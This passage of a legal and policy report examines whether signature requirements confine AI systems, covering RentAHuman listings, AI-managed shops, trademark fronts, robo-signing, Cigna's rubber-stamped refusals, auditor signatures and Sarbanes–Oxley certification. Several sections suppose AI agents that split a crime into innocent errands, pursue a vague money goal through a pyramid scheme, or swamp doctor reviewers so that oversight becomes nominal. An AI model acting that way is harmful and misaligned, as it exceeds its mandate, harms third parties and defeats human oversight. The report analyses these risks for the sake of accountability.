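The site labelled 72 of the tasks as linked to an agent or bot and 676 as linked to a human. High scores were about equally common in the two groups, at 58.3% and 55.9%. Physical action was more common in the agent group (75.0% against 44.7%), as one might expect, since AI agents have no bodies. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names and nobody had verified the labels, so these figures are weak evidence about AI agents in general.

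The audit also gives a reason to doubt simple screening. Its keyword search found only about one in ten of the listings that human coders marked as requiring proof of identity. That search had a different purpose from Mehta and Deshkumar's rules, but it shows how easily phrase matching can miss a request for someone's identity.

### Evidence about fronts

Four of the 303 listings, just over 1%, were identity listings. The most explicit one came through the ordinary web page, so a person probably posted it. It resembles the arrangements that got North Korean workers into American companies more than it resembles a nominee directorship.

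The 72 applications for the related listing are better evidence of supply than of demand. The applicants responded openly to an advertiser who also wanted someone to pose as another professional. But applying takes almost no effort, and some applicants might have refused once they understood the job.

Neither study had a category for signing documents or serving as a director, so neither shows how common such requests are. Both also covered only public listings. An agent on RentAHuman can message a worker directly, and anyone who wants a front has good reason to do that or to look elsewhere. The woman who recruited British directors for £450 a time did so on Facebook. The lack of such listings in the published results is therefore only weak evidence that nobody wants to hire people for these roles.

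The platform does show that software can find and pay a willing stranger without having criminal contacts. That could be enough where the law accepts any adult who passes an identity check, as it does for company directors, but not for an engineer's seal or an investigator's form, which require a qualified person. A few scientists have joined RentAHuman to offer specialist skills, according to The Debrief's *AI meatspace*, but offering expertise is very different from selling the use of a licence.

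### Shops with an AI manager

A one-off errand creates few legal duties, but a shop creates more because it needs premises, permits and staff. An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. RentAHuman says one of its own experiments is an AI-managed laundromat.

An AI manager can make many of the decisions a human manager would, including whom to hire. But Luna is not a legal person, so a human or a company has to be the tenant, hold any licences and employ the staff. If the shop failed to pay its rent or its staff, the landlord or the workers would have a claim against that human or company, whoever had made the decisions. Even under Delaware's bill, the employer would be the company, not the software managing it.

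In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a more extreme case, which JURIST retells. A company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and finally buys back its own shares until it has no owner. In a shop like Andon Market, software takes over management first, while people still own the business and do the physical work. The owners have money at stake, so they have a reason to watch the manager, unlike a nominee who has been paid and is no longer involved.

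On RentAHuman, it can be harder to tell who the worker's contract is with. It might be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform. JURIST complains that the site avoids this question by saying that agents "hire" people. The law on electronic agents partly answers it by generally treating the program as a tool of whoever uses it, but a worker who hasn't been paid would still have to find out who that was.

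The worker might also be entitled to employment rights. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. Courts in Amsterdam and France have since ruled the other way. JURIST argues that software which specifies every detail of a task strengthens the case for employment rights. Someone who works regular shifts under an AI manager would have a better claim than someone an agent pays once to water a tree.

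### Responsibility for an innocent-looking errand

An agent could also hire someone for a small part of a harmful plan without telling them about the rest. JURIST gives an example in which several workers each note one ordinary fact about the same person's day. No worker knows about the others, and only the agent and its user can see that together they are spying on that person. Human criminals have long divided work this way, but an agent could write and assign the tasks much faster.

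English law has an old rule for people who take part in a crime without knowing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates it with *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder even though he had not given the child the apple himself. The wife was not guilty because she was an "innocent agent".

The same reasoning would usually protect a hired worker who didn't know about the plan. It would give less protection to someone who suspected a crime and deliberately asked no questions, because a court can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. The person who answered the listing for a job-interview stand-in would find it hard to claim innocence, because the work itself was deceptive.

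A user who plans a crime and has an AI agent hire people to carry it out is about as guilty as one who hires them directly. Guilt is harder to assign when the user wanted something lawful. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money", after which the agent hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the law does not recognise the agent as capable of having a guilty mind. If the workers were also innocent, there may be nobody to convict.

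*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, it finds one party clearly liable, ten whose liability depends on what they knew, intended or neglected, and nine not liable. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which current law never holds liable, and a prosecutor needs only one guilty party in each scenario.

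The gap exists when the user is innocent or impossible to trace. If the user cannot be traced, the worker may be the only human the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to blame the worker. Someone who delivered a package for $25 could then end up as a front without having agreed to lend anyone their name.

Victims may do better with a claim for damages, because they do not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, though they may still have to show that it was foreseeable. JURIST points out that an agent with a broad goal can give a worker an instruction that its user never wrote and could not have predicted. Even without predicting the exact instruction, however, a user who gives an agent money, a vague goal and no limits could reasonably foresee that it might hire someone to do something harmful.

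*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes holding both users and workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, where the risk is common knowledge. This makes sense for users, who decide how much money and freedom to give the agent. It is much harsher on workers, who see one small task and usually can't tell whether a person or a program assigned it.

Mehta and Deshkumar would put more of the burden on platforms and the makers of agent software. They want every listing to show whether software posted it, and a human to approve riskier listings, such as those that recruit large numbers of people, before they appear. The approver could stop a suspicious task before anyone was hired, but would see only that listing and might miss the plan it belonged to.

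## Signing in bulk: trademark lawyers, foreclosure affidavits and insurance doctors

Anyone whose signature the law requires has limited time to read what they sign, as would a human approving listings on a platform like RentAHuman. Few signatory requirements limit how many documents one person may sign. Dividing the signer's working time by the number of signatures gives the most time they could have spent on each document, on average. If that average is very short, the signer can't have reviewed every document carefully, though a long average doesn't prove that they read anything.

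| Who signed | Volume | Time per signature |
|---|---|---|
| US lawyers named on one Chinese company's trademark filings | More than 19,000 submissions | At times three minutes or less between filings |
| A mortgage company employee, 2010 | 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month | About 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| A health insurer's doctors, 2022 | More than 300,000 refusals in two months | 1.2 seconds |

### Why foreign trademark applicants need an American lawyer

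A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that tells customers who sells a product. To register one in the United States, an applicant usually has to show that the mark is in use there, for example with a photograph of it on the goods. Until August 2019, foreign applicants could apply without a lawyer.

Foreign trademark applications rose from 70,853 in the 2015 fiscal year to 115,402 in 2017, and the share filed without a lawyer rose from 25.4% to 44.0%, according to the USPTO's *Requirement of U.S. Licensed Attorney for Foreign Trademark Applicants and Registrants* (2019). Among American applications, the share filed without a lawyer rose only from 25.3% to 28.5%. Many of the foreign applicants who claimed to be representing themselves seemed to be using unauthorised agents abroad, and many of the photographs they submitted were mock-ups or digitally altered. The office estimated that tens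 of thousands of applications were tainted.

The office could bar an agent from practice or threaten prosecution for false statements, but neither had much effect on people outside the country. Barred agents typically carried on, often on a larger scale. American lawyers can lose their licences and must make a reasonable inquiry into the facts before filing. For that reason, the office has since 3 August 2019 required anyone domiciled outside the United States to use a US-licensed lawyer for trademark matters.

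This made an honest application more expensive. In 2017 lawyers charged a median of $775 to prepare and file an application and another $1,000 to see it through examination. A filing firm could save its customers most of that by finding a lawyer who would accept a small fee for doing no work.

Most commenters supported the proposal, but some predicted that applicants would give false American addresses or misuse lawyers' details. The office promised to hide lawyers' bar numbers from public view in its database and to train its examiners to notice suspicious information, but said it couldn't investigate every address. By the time Moran wrote *New Trademark Rule Requires Foreign Applicants and Registrants to Use U.S.-Licensed Attorney*, American lawyers were already receiving offers of payment for the use of their bar details. Moran warned that accepting one would probably break the rules of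 professional conduct.

### Lawyers' names on 52,000 filings

On 6 August 2025 the USPTO terminated more than 52,000 applications and registrations connected to a foreign firm, Shenzhen Seller Growth Network Technology. The USPTO (2025) said the firm had asked US-licensed lawyers to cooperate, then misused their credentials and faked their electronic signatures. According to Mondaq, the firm had contracted with the lawyers to get around the 2019 rule, and it submitted false evidence of use in at least 2,500 applications.

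The lawyers in such schemes are not all equally to blame. One who rents out a bar number knows that somebody else will use it, but may not know how often. Others never agreed to take part. The law firm Leydig cites a report that Chinese firms filed applications in the name of a lawyer who had died.

A lawyer working 2,000 hours a year would have needed 26 years to spend an hour on each of Seller Growth's filings. Several lawyers could have shared the work, but the business clearly did not need them to do any of it.

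In January 2026 the office sought sanctions against another company based in China over more than 19,000 submissions, which it said were made in the names of American lawyers who had not reviewed them. Varona (2026), in *USPTO Seeks 'Serious Sanctions' For Chinese Co.'s 19K Apps*, reported that some were submitted no more than three minutes apart. Reviewing 19,000 submissions for even three minutes each would have taken 950 hours.

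The heaviest penalty often falls on the applicant. In June 2025 the USPTO ruled in a case against Stelcore Management Services that nobody can correct an improper signature afterwards if the signer meant to evade the rules, and that such a signature may invalidate the registration. A small business that paid a filing firm in good faith could therefore lose its trademark.

The USPTO's *Bartholomew Final Order* (2026) restates the rule that the person named as the signer must enter the signature personally and may not delegate the task. Lawyers who break this rule can lose the right to practise before the office, which may also report them to their state bar.

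The USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the office had issued 11 more orders in six months, targeting around 10,500 applications and registrations. It also reports over 52,000 removals in the previous fiscal year, nearly all of which seem to have been Seller Growth's. Together the two groups total about 62,500, although the office had not yet removed all of the newer group.

### Whether the rule created the fronts

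Before the 2019 rule, foreign applicants did not need an American lawyer's name. Offers to rent one appeared as soon as the office announced the rule, and Seller Growth later signed up lawyers specifically to satisfy it. This is good evidence that a new signatory requirement can create a market for people who sign in name only.

It doesn't show that the rule made the trademark register less accurate. Unauthorised agents were already submitting false evidence before 2019, so some of the later fraud would have happened without the rule, which only added another false name to the form. Many foreign applicants may also have hired a lawyer who did the job properly. In 2017, 56% of foreign applicants had a lawyer even though the office did not require one.

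The number of cancelled filings is a poor measure of the change, because the office also became better at finding fraud. The same 2019 rule required applicants to give their home or business address. The office made filers log in from October 2019 and verify their identities from August 2022. Account records can help investigators connect thousands of filings to one firm, which was much harder when anyone could submit a form without logging in. In 2020, Congress passed a law that made it easier to cancel registrations for marks not in use.

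The rule made the filings easier for the office to remove, though it had failed to keep them out. Proving that each of the 52,000 trademarks was not in use would have been an enormous job. Once the office had shown that Seller Growth was faking lawyers' signatures, it decided that it could not rely on anything the firm had submitted, and it terminated the whole group.

### Robo-signing at GMAC

The trademark lawyers were lending their names to outsiders. In the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, mortgage companies used their own employees.

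In many states, a lender must go to court to foreclose (take and sell the home of a borrower who has stopped paying). To win without a trial, the lender normally submits an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knows the relevant facts. Mortgage companies had a few employees sign huge numbers of these affidavits, a practice known as robo-signing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*.

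The best-known robo-signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania. In August 2009 he signed an affidavit about a loan to Nicole Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine. It stated that he had custody and control of the loan records and that a true copy of the loan note was attached. Bradbury's lawyer questioned him under oath on 7 June 2010, and the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) records how he worked:

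1. An outside lawyer drafted the affidavit, including the sums owed, and uploaded it to a shared computer system.
2. Stephan's staff printed it and stamped his name and title on it, without checking whether the information was accurate.
3. Stephan compared the borrower's name and the main figures with GMAC's records, and then signed.
4. His staff took the paper to a notary, who certified that Stephan had sworn to it, although he was not there.

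Stephan did not read every paragraph or check that the attachments were present. He agreed that he did not know whether anything in an affidavit was true except the balances and the due date. He knew that judges relied on the affidavits.

He estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. If he did nothing else for 21 eight-hour days a month, he had 1.3 to 1.7 minutes for each document. The ABA Journal gives a figure of 1.5 minutes, based on 10,000 documents a month, but signing that many at that pace would have taken him nearly 12 hours a day.

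Stephan testified that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, signing 400 documents a day would have taken more than 33 hours. Some of the 400 were deeds and other papers that may have been quicker to sign, so he could have spent longer than average on each affidavit, but hardly as long as he said.

Unlike Phil Crowshaw, Stephan was not a hired front. He had a real job, he could look up the records, and the sums he checked may usually have been right. GMAC didn't pay him by the document. He had received three days of training for the role and believed he was following company policy. But he falsely claimed to know things he had never looked at.

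Other companies had similar arrangements. ProPublica reported that Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase bank employee, admitted she did not herself know the facts in her documents, but said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

### How robo-signing came to light

Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer representing Bradbury for free, questioned Stephan. He had noticed Stephan's name on several documents and asked another Maine lawyer, Geoffrey Lewis, for help. Stephan had given similar testimony in a Florida case six months earlier. GMAC halted foreclosures in 23 states in mid-September 2010, and the Washington Post cited both depositions in a story a few days later.

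Each judge had seen only the affidavits in their own court, where a single signature did not look unusual. The volume became obvious only when somebody asked Stephan how many he signed. A court could have asked this at any time, but usually only the homeowner has a reason to, and many homeowners facing foreclosure cannot afford a lawyer.

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, Ally. It was worth about $25 billion, mostly in help for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. It also required the companies to make sure that anyone signing an affidavit had first reviewed reliable evidence. The settlement covered many other abuses, so the $25 billion does not measure the cost of false signatures alone.

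Another ProPublica investigation found that GMAC kept relying on older documents Stephan had signed. Replacing them would have required someone to do the review he had skipped.

### Cigna's doctors

Stephan compared some figures before he signed. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused claims without even opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

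Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This used to protect patients with small bills, though lawmakers may not have intended it to. Having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor then review it cost up to a few hundred dollars, so if a test cost about the same, it was cheaper for Cigna to pay for the test.

More than a decade ago, Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had hired to find savings, led a team that listed the medical conditions for which Cigna would accept particular tests and treatments. The system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the codes on a claim with the list. Cigna automatically pays the claims that match and sends the rest in batches to a company doctor, who signs the refusals electronically. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who estimated that 50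 refusals took ten seconds.

Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review could have cost more than that, so the change made financial sense only if the doctors did not review the claims.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

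One of the patients refused was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled Cigna, and the company paid. Few patients would go to that much trouble over $350, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

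Van Terheyden had suspected from the vague wording of his letter that nobody had looked at his case closely, but he had no way to check. The reporters could check because former employees talked to them and because Cigna kept a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx claims each doctor handled, with figures that made its reviews look implausible.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, cheap procedures, and that patients have already had the treatment, so they don't miss out on care. Cigna (2023) described the system as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that the refusals made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. The company said in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm* that the system covered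 about 50 diagnoses for which claims, including those for chemical peels, are often medically unnecessary.

Some of this is fair. A cosmetic chemical peel may not need much medical thought, and a doctor who helped write the list has arguably judged many similar claims in advance. But a small share of a huge number of claims still affects many people, who had to pay the bill or appeal. The number of claims PxDx approves is also irrelevant to whether a doctor reviewed the ones it rejected.

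It is harder to say how many refusals were wrong. ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a congressional committee chair, noted in a letter to Cigna that about 80% of certain other refusals were overturned on appeal. We can't infer PxDx's error rate from that figure, because those refusals concerned requests for approval before treatment, and people tend to appeal when they have a strong case.

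### The court case over who decided

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and state law allowed only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to deny a request as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it had complied with the plans and the law because its doctors made the final decision.

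Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in March 2025. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) holds that a plan requiring a medical director to make the decision does not allow an algorithm to make it "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached that view even under the legal standard most favourable to Cigna. He added that, as alleged, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software.

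The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. But Cigna produced evidence that three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff, had never had a claim go through PxDx, and the judge dismissed their complaints about the system. He also dismissed everyone's claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the parts of their plans that entitled them to the money.

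In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. That admission could matter more than whether PxDx is called an algorithm.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. Under the timetable in Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the California patients planned to ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so nobody had yet decided whether Cigna's doctors broke the law.

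### California's SB 1120

California tightened its rules while the case was going on. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or other software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

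This answers two of Cigna's arguments for future cases. An insurer can't avoid the law by saying that its software isn't an algorithm, because the law covers other software too. A doctor who never opened the file also couldn't easily claim to have considered the patient's history.

However, the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on the number of decisions a doctor may sign in a day. It also does not cover health plans that employers fund themselves, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules. But Drozd held that, for insured plans, federal law leaves room for California's older requirement that a medical professional make the decision, and an insurer challenging SB 1120 would have to address that reasoning.

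### Software decides and a doctor signs

Of these cases, PxDx is the closest to what a company might do with a modern AI system, though it is much simpler. The software produced the decision and a licensed doctor supplied the signature the law required, so nobody had to recruit a stranger or forge anything. Cigna's doctors had an employer that measured their speed, whereas an engineer who stamps someone else's plans usually has a client to please.

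An AI system whose goal was to cut an insurer's costs could therefore get refusals signed without deceiving the doctors, by sending them more than they had time to read and relying on them to sign anyway. The doctors could object, and some of Cigna's former doctors said they had found the system unfair, but the refusals continued. Research on human oversight gives further reasons to doubt that reviewers are an effective check, even when they have enough time.

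A newer system would also be harder to detect. PxDx worked from a fixed list, and van Terheyden became suspicious because his letter was vague. Current AI could read the whole medical record and write a detailed, personal explanation for each refusal. Its decisions might well be better than PxDx's, but its letters would look as if a doctor had thought about the case even if none had.

AI could also help doctors do real reviews, by showing them the two or three pages of a file that matter and pointing out the best argument for paying the claim. That might reduce a 20-minute review to five minutes without making it a formality. An insurer would have to want this, since paying a doctor for five minutes still costs far more than paying for 1.2 seconds.

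Regulators could start by collecting each doctor's number of decisions and time per decision, figures Cigna already recorded. This would expose the crudest cases, although a company could respond by making doctors keep each file open for a few minutes. A better check would be to slip in test claims that the software had wrongly marked for refusal, much as American investigators submitted a fake surgical gel to ethics committees. A doctor who signed all of them would struggle to argue that the decisions were their own.

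## Company accounts: auditors and chief executives who sign by name

The best evidence on how much care a signature adds in ordinary work comes from auditing. A single scandal like Cigna's, where doctors signed without reviewing anything, can't show this. An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. Listed companies publish their accounts and the auditor's opinion every year, and several countries began requiring the name of the person in charge of the audit, each on a known date. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of audits from before and after the change.

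### The partner's own name

A firm usually does the audit, and one of its partners leads the work. In Britain the report used to carry only the firm's signature. Section 503 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires the lead partner to sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. According to the Act's official notes, this changed the previous law to implement an EU directive. The requirement took effect for financial years ending from April 2009.

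The partner must be qualified to audit the company. Published copies of the report must give the partner's name, unless the company reasonably believes that this would put someone at serious risk of violence or intimidation. Signing does not add to the partner's civil liability. If the rule makes partners more careful, it is probably because they care about their reputation or conscience, not because they fear larger damages.

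The United States considered the same rule and adopted a weaker one. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, suggested that lead partners should sign. It argued that "the act of signing itself" affects how accountable people feel. An association of institutional investors agreed. The accounting firms replied that partners already had a reputation to protect, and that a signature would increase legal risk and therefore fees.

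After six years of argument, the board settled for having firms name the lead partner on Form AP, which it publishes on its website. Firms have had to do this since 31 January 2017. They generally have 35 days to file the form after the audit report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). The partner still signs only the firm's name on the audit report. Form AP does need a personal signature, but any authorised partner or officer of the firm can type it. That person does not certify the quality of the audit, only that they are authorised to sign, that they have reviewed the form, and that, as far as they know, it contains no important false or misleading statement and omits nothing the instructions require.

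### Measuring a careful audit

Outsiders can't see how careful an audit was, so researchers look for signs of it in the company's accounts. The most common measure is discretionary accruals. Accruals are amounts that count towards profit before cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Researchers estimate a normal level for each company and treat the rest as discretionary. A large remainder suggests that managers adjusted the profit and the auditor let them, although an unusual year can also produce one at an honest company.

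Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. If the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, the difference between the two changes measures the rule's effect.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, examined the first year of the British rule. Discretionary accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold that managers have a motive to reach. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which express a reservation about the accounts, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the conclusion that audit quality had improved. In one comparison, with 2,104 observations, the fall in discretionary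 accruals was larger in Britain than in the other group by 0.041, or about 4% of a company's assets.

### Little change in the United States

Li then helped test the American rule and found much less. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, whose audit reports came out in the first five months of the rule. It compares these companies' changes from a year earlier with the changes in two other groups.

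One group consisted of large companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posted the recording or transcript online, so Form AP revealed nothing new. The other group had received their audit reports in the seven months before the rule took effect.

| Measure | Simple change from the year before | Compared with companies that already named the partner | Compared with companies audited just before the rule |
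|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Predicted risk of misstated accounts | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Apparently wrong opinions on financial controls | More common | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Audit fees | Higher | About 4% higher | No clear difference |

The first column shows that some aspects of audits improved after partners were named, one got worse, and audits became more expensive. Most of those changes also occurred in companies that the rule did not affect, so the column alone does not show that naming partners caused them. The team tried six further measures of quality, and only one showed an effect: companies became somewhat quicker to report bad news in their earnings. With nine measures, one positive result could easily be luck. A third comparison, with British companies,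 also found no effect on quality or fees.

Even if the American study was too small to detect a real effect, that is unlikely to explain the whole gap with Britain. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partner, the 95% confidence interval for discretionary accruals ran from −0.019 to 0.014. The British estimate of −0.041 is well outside that range, though a modest American improvement is still possible.

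Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same rule. They found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year and that audits finished sooner. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the paper compared companies only with their own past. When Cunningham and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, they found similar improvements, but most disappeared once they added a comparison group.

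### The British result in doubt

Later studies of Britain also disagree. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts had better information about British companies after the rule, partly because audits had improved. But *The facade of accountability* (2025) found that discretionary accruals in Britain rose after the rule, compared with four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier. British companies also did more "real" earnings management, which means changing operations to reach a profit target, for example by postponing research.

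*The facade of accountability* interprets the signature as a symbol that let companies appear well audited while they kept manipulating their earnings. That is possible, but the accounts can't show what managers were thinking. It is more worrying that two studies of the same reform found opposite effects on the same kind of measure. The rule came in during the financial crisis, which hit some countries and industries harder than others, so the result may depend heavily on which companies a researcher chooses for comparison. The Netherlands also introduced partner signatures, with no substantial change in audit quality.

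Taken together, these studies are weak evidence that a personal signature makes auditors more careful. They are not evidence that signatures are useless, because they measure only the effect of adding an individual's name to an audit that already carried the name of a firm, which could lose clients or be sued.

### Signing, being named and what was already there

If the British improvement was real, the American rule might still not have repeated it, because a British partner signs the opinion itself, while an American partner's name goes on a separate form that few investors may ever look up. In a simulated audit market in a laboratory, participants misreported less when their names were disclosed, and less still when they also had to sign, although they had no auditing careers to lose.

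American partners also faced stronger deterrents than British partners before the rule. The PCAOB inspects their work and can punish them personally, and investors can bring class actions, which Britain did not allow in the same way. Someone who already expects inspections and lawsuits may not change much when their name appears on a website. By that reasoning, a signature should add most where other supervision is weak, but nobody has tested this well.

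Naming can also change behaviour in unhelpful ways. One theoretical model described by Cunningham and colleagues predicts that named partners will gather more evidence and report more cautiously than is worthwhile. In the model in Deng, Kim and Ye's *Audit Partner Identification*, partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers. These effects could partly cancel out any extra care and help explain why the measured results are so mixed.

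The American studies cover only the first of the several years over which the PCAOB expected investors to build up a record of each partner's audits. Companies that correct a misstated account typically do so more than two years later, so Cunningham and colleagues had to use a predicted risk of misstatement rather than actual corrections. The PCAOB also meant investors to read the names alongside other indicators of audit quality. It set aside a project on such indicators after Donald Trump's election, and the project came up again when the board asked the public about its priorities in 2026, Thomson Reuters reported in *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard-Setting Priorities for the First Time*.

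This argument should not rely on a well-known psychology paper, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012). In it, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Their main evidence from outside the laboratory was the mileage that drivers reported to a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers and others failed to reproduce the effect in new experiments. The following year, outside researchers showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Even a sound result would have shown only that it matters where people sign a form, not whether a signature makes professional work more careful.

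### The chief executive's certificate

Auditors check accounts that a company's managers have prepared. After the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify those accounts.

The Act requires two certificates. Under section 302, the officers state that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's financial controls. Under section 906, they certify that the report fully complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances "in all material respects". Section 906 also adds a criminal penalty, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

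An officer who signs the section 906 certificate knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. These penalties are far heavier than those a British nominee director faces for neglecting a company, and they should make it much harder to hire a nominal head for a listed company for a few hundred pounds.

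But both levels of the offence require knowledge. A chief executive who signs false accounts after reading them carelessly has not committed this crime, unless a court finds that he deliberately avoided learning the truth. Missouri's engineering board did not have to prove knowledge after the Hyatt collapse, because sealing an unchecked drawing was enough for Jack Gillum to lose his certificate.

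It is hard to measure whether the certificates have made executives more careful. Congress imposed them on listed companies together with new rules on auditors and financial controls, so there is no obvious comparison group and no way to separate the effect of one reform from the effects of the others.

### The HealthSouth trial

Richard Scrushy, who founded the Alabama rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. The company had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and five former chief financial officers testified against him, as PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports.

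Nobody disputed Scrushy's signature, so the case was about what he knew. According to American Medical News (2005), prosecutors played secretly recorded conversations in which he seemed to make suspicious remarks, and the defence replied that his subordinates had planned the fraud to get rich from the share price and then turned on him to save themselves. The witnesses hoped for shorter sentences, which gave them a reason to lie. EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal* concludes that the prosecutors had no independent evidence tying him to the fraud, which suggests that the recordings were not conclusive.

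The defence finished its case without calling Scrushy, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining charges.

Lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant for the Act. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the law professor John Coffee attributed the verdict largely to a sympathetic local jury and noted that false certification was only one of the 36 counts. Charna Sherman, a defence lawyer, called it "a real blow" to what Congress had intended. She also thought junior executives might now hesitate to cooperate with prosecutors, because those who did so at HealthSouth were convicted while their boss went free.

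Coffee is right that one jury in Scrushy's home town is a poor guide to the next trial. Earlier that year, a New York jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, the head of the telephone company WorldCom, although he too said he had not known about his subordinates' fraud. With any jury, though, prosecutors would have had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, which was the hardest part of their case. The certificate gave them an extra charge but did not make that knowledge easier to prove. Once the jurors doubted that he had taken part in the fraud, they had little basis for finding that he knew about it.

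AI could make that proof harder or easier. A chief executive whose accounts came from an AI system could claim, as Scrushy did, to have trusted false work, and there might be no finance chief to testify otherwise. But the system may have kept a record of every instruction and warning. A message telling it to find another $50 million of profit would be better evidence than testimony from a colleague seeking a shorter sentence. If the executive had only asked for the finished accounts and signed them, the record would show how little he had reviewed, but under section 906 that alone would not be a crime.

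## When a signature requirement confines an AI system and when it does not

An AI system that drew up false accounts for a listed company would need a chief executive to certify them, and that person would risk up to 20 years in prison. If its plan needed a new British company instead, an adult with a passport might front it for £500. The law requires an accountable human in both cases, but a chief executive willing to sign is much harder to find. The table compares the nine requirements.

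| Requirement | Who must sign | What the signer must know or do | Who else checks | What a false signature costs | Can the signer refuse? | How scarce are signers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | A human inventor | Have conceived the invention (US test) | Nobody checks the name before the grant; competitors may later | Mainly the owner's patent | Yes, but usually wants the patent | Plentiful if nobody investigates |
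| Engineering design | A licensed engineer | Control and supervise the work | City permit office before; licensing board after a complaint | The licence | Yes | Scarce |
| Drug trial | A qualified investigator, alongside the sponsor | Conduct or supervise the trial | Ethics committee and FDA before; monitors and inspectors during | A career, and prison for fraud | Yes, and so can patients | Scarce |
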